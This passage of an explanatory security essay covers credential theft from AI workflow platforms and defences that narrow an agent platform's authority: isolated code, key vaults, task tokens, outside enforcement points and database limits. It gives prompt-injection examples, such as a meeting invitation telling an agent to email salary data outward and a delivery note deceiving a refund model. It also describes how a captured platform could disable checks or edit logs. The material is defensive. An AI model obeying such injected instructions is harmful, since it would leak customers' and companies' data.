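Mercor has not explained how the intruder got from the malware to the stored data. Lapsus$ claimed to have breached Mercor's Tailscale network, a private network that links a company's machines over the internet. Stolen credentials could have made such a breach possible, but the claim comes only from the attackers.

The wider campaign is better documented. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* describes what the security firm saw at unnamed victims of TeamPCP, the group behind the poisoned Trivy and LiteLLM releases. Within hours of the first thefts, the intruders were testing stolen keys with TruffleHog, an open-source program that contacts the service behind each key to see whether it still works. As little as a day later, they were listing the databases, file stores, servers and saved secrets that working Amazon keys could reach.

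The attackers then copied data from file stores and databases and downloaded code repositories in bulk. In some cases they also used an Amazon application management feature to run commands inside victims' running applications. The stolen data could contain more credentials, which would let the attackers repeat the process elsewhere.

Like the Drift intruder, the attackers used genuine credentials and standard cloud features, but they made little effort to hide. Wiz found that they gave some resources names such as "massive-exfil". A company watching its cloud logs could have caught them, but it would have had to act quickly because the keys were in use within hours.

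Wiz could not rule out that TeamPCP had shared the stolen keys with other groups. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) confirmed in July that the group collaborates with other criminals, and warned that they are likely to use the stolen data and credentials long after the original attack. Such sharing could explain how Lapsus$ came to offer Mercor's files, but there is no public proof that it happened.

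## Ways to limit the platform's authority

In the Drift and TeamPCP thefts, the stolen credentials were genuine, permitted more than any one task needed, and worked from the attackers' own machines. A company can change all three conditions, but each change stops some attackers and barely affects others.

An attacker who deceives the model can use only the tools in its workflow, but one who captures the platform's process isn't limited to those tools. The refund workflow is a useful test of both cases, in the version where the model chooses which order to look up and the platform also stores ten credentials for other departments.

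### Running users' code away from the keys

An n8n expression that inserts a customer's name does not need the database password. Cohen and Fogel therefore recommend running users' code in one process and handling credentials in another, with a narrow, authenticated channel between them. Code that escaped its sandbox would then have no credentials in its own process. The operating system would enforce this separation, and it changes far more slowly than JavaScript, which a blocklist has to keep up with.

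Zapier's separate environments for customers' Python and JavaScript are a version of this, and researchers have found two serious flaws in them.

The first was the environment that everyone in an account shared until 2022. Zenity's *Zapescape organization wide control over Code by Zapier* explains that any member, whatever their role, could take control of this environment and read colleagues' code and data, including any passwords those colleagues had passed to it. The attacker could do this from a private folder that administrators could not inspect. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-28802 Detail*, Zapier had meant to enforce different roles within an account. The attacker could not reach other companies' accounts.

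Token Security's *Zapocalypse* (2026) describes a flaw that exposed Zapier's own credentials. Before running a customer's Python, Zapier deleted Amazon credentials from the environment's settings, but it ran the Python in the same process, where the deleted values were still in memory. The credentials belonged to a role that could read Zapier's private collection of software images, although Zapier had written in a code comment that the deletion was not a security measure because the role allowed nothing. One image contained a token for publishing code that loads in every logged-in customer's browser. The researchers published no code with it, and Zapier revoked the token and restricted the role within four days of their report.

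An attacker who published such code could have acted as any logged-in user, but would not have received the tokens for that user's connected services, because those stay on Zapier's servers. Neither report describes anyone reading the stored tokens. The failures came from what Zapier had left inside the isolation boundary, so a company that isolates its users' code also has to check what the isolated process can still reach.

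n8n now warns against its older expression engine, which has no such isolation, and plans to deprecate it. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076*, which describes a later escape from n8n's sandbox, suggests switching to the isolated engine as a stopgap for companies that cannot update at once.

In the refund workflow, this measure doesn't stop a hostile delivery note from deceiving the model, because the note can do that without running as code. The measure does close one route to capture. An attacker who breaks out of an expression gets the order data that the expression was using, but one who takes over the process that logs in to the database still gets all 12 credentials. The shop also has to maintain a second process and accept some delay whenever data passes between the two.

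### Attaching keys outside the model's context

If a developer pastes a key into a prompt, the platform may copy it into the conversation history, logs and memory, and the model may repeat it to a stranger. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to handle privileged operations in code instead of giving access tokens to the model. Its list for the Model Context Protocol includes an entry on mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this guidance and tests one way of following it.

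In one design, a vault keeps a record for each outside service, with the service's address, the key and how to present it. The model and the code it runs receive only the record's name. When the code sends a request to the service, a trusted component adds the key to the outgoing request, but only if the request is going to the address in the record.

Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on a working product on 27 September 2026, and all gave the results they had written down in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code making it had no key, which showed that the vault had attached one. The code then searched for the key in its own settings, in its outgoing request and in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and found nothing. Three services that send back whatever they receive did not return the key either. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, as expected,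 because the vault was attaching GitHub's key only to requests for GitHub.

A second connection failed because the vault was set to send the key for an economic data service in a request header, but the service required it in the web address. The failed request did not expose anything. A company moving 12 credentials into a vault should expect some faults like this.

The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they chose the checks themselves. They did not test redirects or a permitted service that had become malicious, and did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys or separates customers. The results show that the design works as described under ordinary conditions, but not that it withstands an attacker.

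They also scored eight risks from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These scores are opinions, but the order of the reductions makes sense because a vault hides the password but still carries out the request.

For that reason, the vault barely helps when the refund model is deceived. The model never had the database password, and it can still request other customers' orders. The vault helps when an attacker takes over the platform, provided that the vault runs somewhere else. The attacker can use all 12 connections but cannot copy the keys, so the access ends when the shop disconnects the platform. A vault that sends the key to the platform for each login, as n8n's external secret stores do, does not provide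 this protection.

### Tokens that cover a single task

Instead of a permanent login to the whole order table, the platform could receive a token that permits one task and expires a few minutes later. Surapani and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this:

- The agent carries a token to each tool. This is simple and suits low-risk reading, but a deceived agent can misuse whatever the token allows.
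- A person or a policy approves the action when it comes up. This suits payments and deletions, but people tire of approving things.
- The service or a gateway checks both the agent and the user at the moment of access. This gives the strongest control, but every party has to agree on how to describe the user and the task.

They suggest choosing by risk, so that one workflow may use all three.

In every arrangement, a handover should never add authority. If *Sᵢ* is the scope after *i* handovers, then *Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ*. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has the infrastructure, and not the agent, work out the new scope by combining two existing ones:

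*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

*R* is the set of records and systems within reach, *A* the kinds of action, *D* the classes of data, and *X* the forbidden combinations of actions. When two scopes are combined, a permission remains only if both contain it, while a prohibition in either one still applies. Suppose the refund task permits reading order 48213 and sending mail to its customer. If the agent delegates the message to a helper whose role covers only sending mail, the helper can write to that customer but cannot read any order.

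Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells authorisation software, built a small broker that issues such tokens and checks each one when an agent uses it. The broker ties a token to the program that received it, so a thief cannot use it from another machine. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one ordinary token. The 8,100 reflects the size of the simulation, but with the broker, the helper's reach depended on its task and would not grow as the company connected more systems.

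The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens, though random forgeries should fail against any sound signature. In a more informative test, the attacker had both the victim program's token and its identity, as an attacker who captures a platform does, and the token worked.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the main burden is running the identity system behind it. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tested the broker inside an existing agent framework or with a live model.

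### What current standards cover

Most of the components needed to limit a platform's authority already exist. OAuth, the family of standards behind the screens where users approve an application's access to an account, has two published extensions that let a token record on whose behalf a program acts and include details such as an amount. Surapani and colleagues found no standard that combines these with narrowing the token's permissions at each handover. OAuth 2.1, on which the Model Context Protocol bases its authorisation rules, was still a draft in August 2026. The most comprehensive proposal was an individual's submission that no standards working group had adopted.

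The protocol's July 2026 version lets a client start with few permissions and request more when an operation needs them. But its rules apply only between one client and one server, and the token does not identify the person behind the request. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a similar gap. Every call goes through Amazon's permission system, but a helper agent uses permissions granted to a role rather than a subset of the permissions the user delegated.

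Practice lags behind the specifications. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 public tool servers that use the protocol. The study found that more than 40% of these servers offered tools without authentication. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

Tokens also expire after a set time rather than when the work ends. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be appropriate as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth.

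In the refund case, the customer has no login from which to derive a token, so something other than the model has to identify the order to the token issuer. If the shop's website does this when the customer submits the form, a manipulated model can reach only the order named on the form. But if the form is part of the platform, as n8n's forms are, an attacker who takes over the platform can fabricate submissions and get a valid token for each.

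### Checking each call at an outside enforcement point

Software outside the model can compare every proposed call with a policy and refuse those that break it. The zero-trust architecture of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rests on the same idea, that a system should keep verifying requests instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the check:

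| Where the check runs | What it can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool and its details | Calls that take another route |
| In the workflow engine | The task so far | Steps that run in other software |
| In the tool connector | The tool and its details | Hidden side effects |
| At a gateway or tool server | The operation, the object and the token | The task, and whether a stranger's text prompted the call |
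| In the operating system | Files, programs and connections | Whether an email or a payment is proper |
| At the service itself | The operation and the account | The person behind the account |

A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to avoid than one close to the data. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for a summary of the week's meetings, where one invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. A check at the mail service would find a valid token and an outside recipient, as it would for much legitimate mail. A check in the workflow engine could refuse the request because it came from an invitation and sending mail was never part of the task. But checks in the workflow engine, beside the model or in a connector normally run as part of the platform, so an attacker who captures the platform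 can switch them off.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification, treats the whole orchestration layer as untrusted. One of its designs puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks all tool calls if it fails, and can hold a doubtful call until someone supplies more information. It does not cover direct database connections, ordinary web requests or commands on the server. If a shop's platform logs in to the order database directly, the gateway would not protect its order lookups. To protect them, the shop would have to put a tool server in front of the database and close every other route to it.

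Checking calls one at a time also misses harmful combinations, such as reading customer records and then emailing a stranger. Muruaga's *X* is a list of such combinations, which the enforcement point compares with everything the agent has done in the session. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the session so that the test didn't rely on the model to resist the attack. No attempts to send data out succeeded with the checks, compared with 75% to 100% without them, depending on the type of attack and the setting.

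The protection depended on how complete the list was. In another set of 544 attempted data thefts, the full list blocked every one, but after Muruaga removed a single pair of actions, 39.9% succeeded. Attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded 60.4% of the time. Splitting a theft across two sessions also worked, because the record of past actions resets each session. Muruaga wrote the rules for each benchmark and designed the adaptive attacks, so an outside attacker might find more gaps.

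The checks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

The refund workflow is harder to restrict because it must read a customer's order and email someone outside the company, a combination the list should forbid. Muruaga's system lets the declared task lift a prohibition, but lifting this one would also permit the theft. The shop needs a rule that the workflow can read only the order on the form and email only the address stored with that order. Muruaga's system leaves such checks to other software.

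With that rule in place, an attacker who deceives the model can get only their own order. If the attacker takes over the platform, the result depends on which component has the database password. If the platform has it and the database accepts it, the attacker can log in directly and bypass the enforcement point.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Errico notes that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute, which leads reviewers to approve requests without reading them, and that attackers have forged approval messages. Surapani and colleagues propose requiring approval only for serious actions and showing the reviewer the recipient, the data involved and the text that prompted the request.

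### Limits at the database

The database can refuse a request no matter what has happened to the software in front of it. Surapani and colleagues describe checks at the service as mature technology. For the refund workflow, three limits could compensate for the fact that the database can't identify who is behind the account.

The shop can give the workflow a read-only account and set the restriction on the account itself, not just in the connector. This still exposes every order the account can read.

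Row-level rules, as in Oracle's expense claims example, narrow this further, but the shop's customers have no database identity for such a rule to check. The shop could instead withdraw access to the table and provide one stored function, a small program inside the database, that takes an order number and an email address and returns the order only if they match. A model deceived by a delivery note could then look up another customer's order only if the attacker already knew the order number and email address.

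A limit on lookups matters most after a capture. Suppose the function returns one order at a time and stops after 500 a day. An attacker who could otherwise copy five million records in 13 minutes would need

*5,000,000 ÷ 500 = 10,000 days*

or about 27 years. In a week, the attacker could take at most 3,500. The matching rule would reduce this again, though a captured platform receives new customers' order numbers and addresses as they fill in the form, and may have older ones in its logs.

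These limits take little effort to set up, but they can delay honest customers. If a faulty product brings in 2,000 refund requests in a day, three-quarters of those customers will have to wait. An attacker could also use up the day's lookups on purpose. The limits protect only the database they are set on, so the payroll login on the same platform needs its own.

### What the attacker still reaches

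The results below follow from the design of each measure and not from an experiment.

| Measure used alone | With a deceived model | With a captured platform |
|---|---|---|
| None | Other customers' orders, sent to the attacker | Everything the 12 credentials permit, and copies of them |
| Separate process for users' code | Other customers' orders | All 12 credentials, unless the attacker controls only the code process |
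| Keys in an outside vault | Other customers' orders | Use of all 12 connections until the shop cuts them off, but no copies |
| Task tokens in place of stored logins | The order on the form | Tasks under way, and any the platform can invent |
| Outside check on order and recipient | The order on the form | Everything, if the platform can still log in directly; otherwise calls that satisfy the rules |
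| Database limits on the order login | Orders whose number and email address the attacker knows | Up to 500 matching orders a day, and everything the other 11 credentials permit |

If the model is deceived, the shop gets most of the benefit from tying the lookup to the form, regardless of where it enforces that restriction. Moving the keys to an outside vault makes almost no difference. If an attacker controls the platform, the shop needs several measures together, because each blocks a route that another leaves open. For example, an outside vault prevents the attacker from copying the keys, but without limits at the database, the attacker can still read the whole order table through the vault.

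Even with every measure in place, including signed responses and attested gateways, an attacker who controls the platform can read what customers write while the attack lasts, because the platform has to read it.

### Whether one platform is safer than scattered keys

If 12 departments each built their own agent, keys would end up in 12 sets of settings files, and nobody would have a full list of them. A central platform gives the company one place to set rules, record calls and cancel access. An employee who leaves loses access to everything at once. The security team can also defend one system better than it could defend 12.

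Scattered keys do leak. Kenney and colleagues cite the security firm GitGuardian, which found 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. GitGuardian sells tools that find such secrets, and its count does not show how many still worked. But separate academic research they also cite found that many leaked keys stayed valid long after publication.

Central stores of secrets also leak, and a single leak can expose more of them. In June 2024 the AI hosting company Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that its customers had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their keys. The concern is older than AI agents. *SandTrap*, a study of services such as Zapier by Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues, described such a platform as effectively a "person-in-the-middle" between the services it connects.

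An example with invented percentages illustrates the tradeoff between separate applications and a central platform. Suppose 12 applications each hold one key and each have a 5% chance of a break-in per year, independently of the others, while a well-defended central platform has a 2% chance.

| | Twelve applications | One platform |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of keys lost per year | 0.6 | 0.24 |
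| Chance of losing at least one | 46% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 12 | Almost zero | 2% |

The platform loses less on average as long as its own risk stays below 5%, but it is far more likely to lose everything. That may matter more, since stolen permissions are more dangerous in combination. However, assuming that the scattered applications fail independently understates the chance that they all fail together. If all 12 had installed the same poisoned release of LiteLLM, they could have lost their keys on the same day.

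A single place to cancel access also helps only if somebody uses it. The stolen Drift tokens still worked for three days after the export from Cloudflare, and LiteLLM overlooked its leaked master key.

If the central rules and records are part of the platform, an attacker who captures it can skip the policy and edit the log. Surapani and colleagues report that NIST's cybersecurity centre has named the integrity of audit records as a gap and called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. In Muruaga's design, the enforcement point writes each entry to separate storage before the action runs, and blocks the action if the storage is unavailable. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so later changes can be detected. Deleting the newest entries would leave no trace in the remaining ones, so the company also has to keep the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

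Moving enforcement outside the platform creates another system that everything depends on. Errico accepts this: "Compromise of the AARM system undermines all guarantees." Muruaga assumes that attackers cannot compromise the enforcement point. Anyone who stole the signing secret from Dantuluri and Sundi's broker could issue any token.

The usual answer is that an enforcement point can be much simpler than a platform because it does not have to run users' code or follow instructions in natural language. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is only about 160 lines long, but products tend to become more complex as they grow. Their employer's commercial system includes a gateway built on components such as LiteLLM, whose releases attackers poisoned twice in 2026.

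It would be better to give the enforcement point only the power to refuse calls. The platform would keep its login to the order database, and a small service in front of the database would also require the enforcement point's signed approval for each lookup. An attacker who captured the platform could then make only the calls that its credentials permit and the enforcement point approves. An attacker who captured only the enforcement point could approve any call but would have no login to make it. To make every call the platform's credentials permit, an attacker would have to capture both the platform and the enforcement point, or the service that checks the login and approval.

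The drawback is that refunds stop if the platform, the enforcement point or the service in front of the database fails. The shop will then be under pressure to allow lookups without approval until the failure is fixed, much as LiteLLM had relaxed its rule for approving releases in the week of the October attack.
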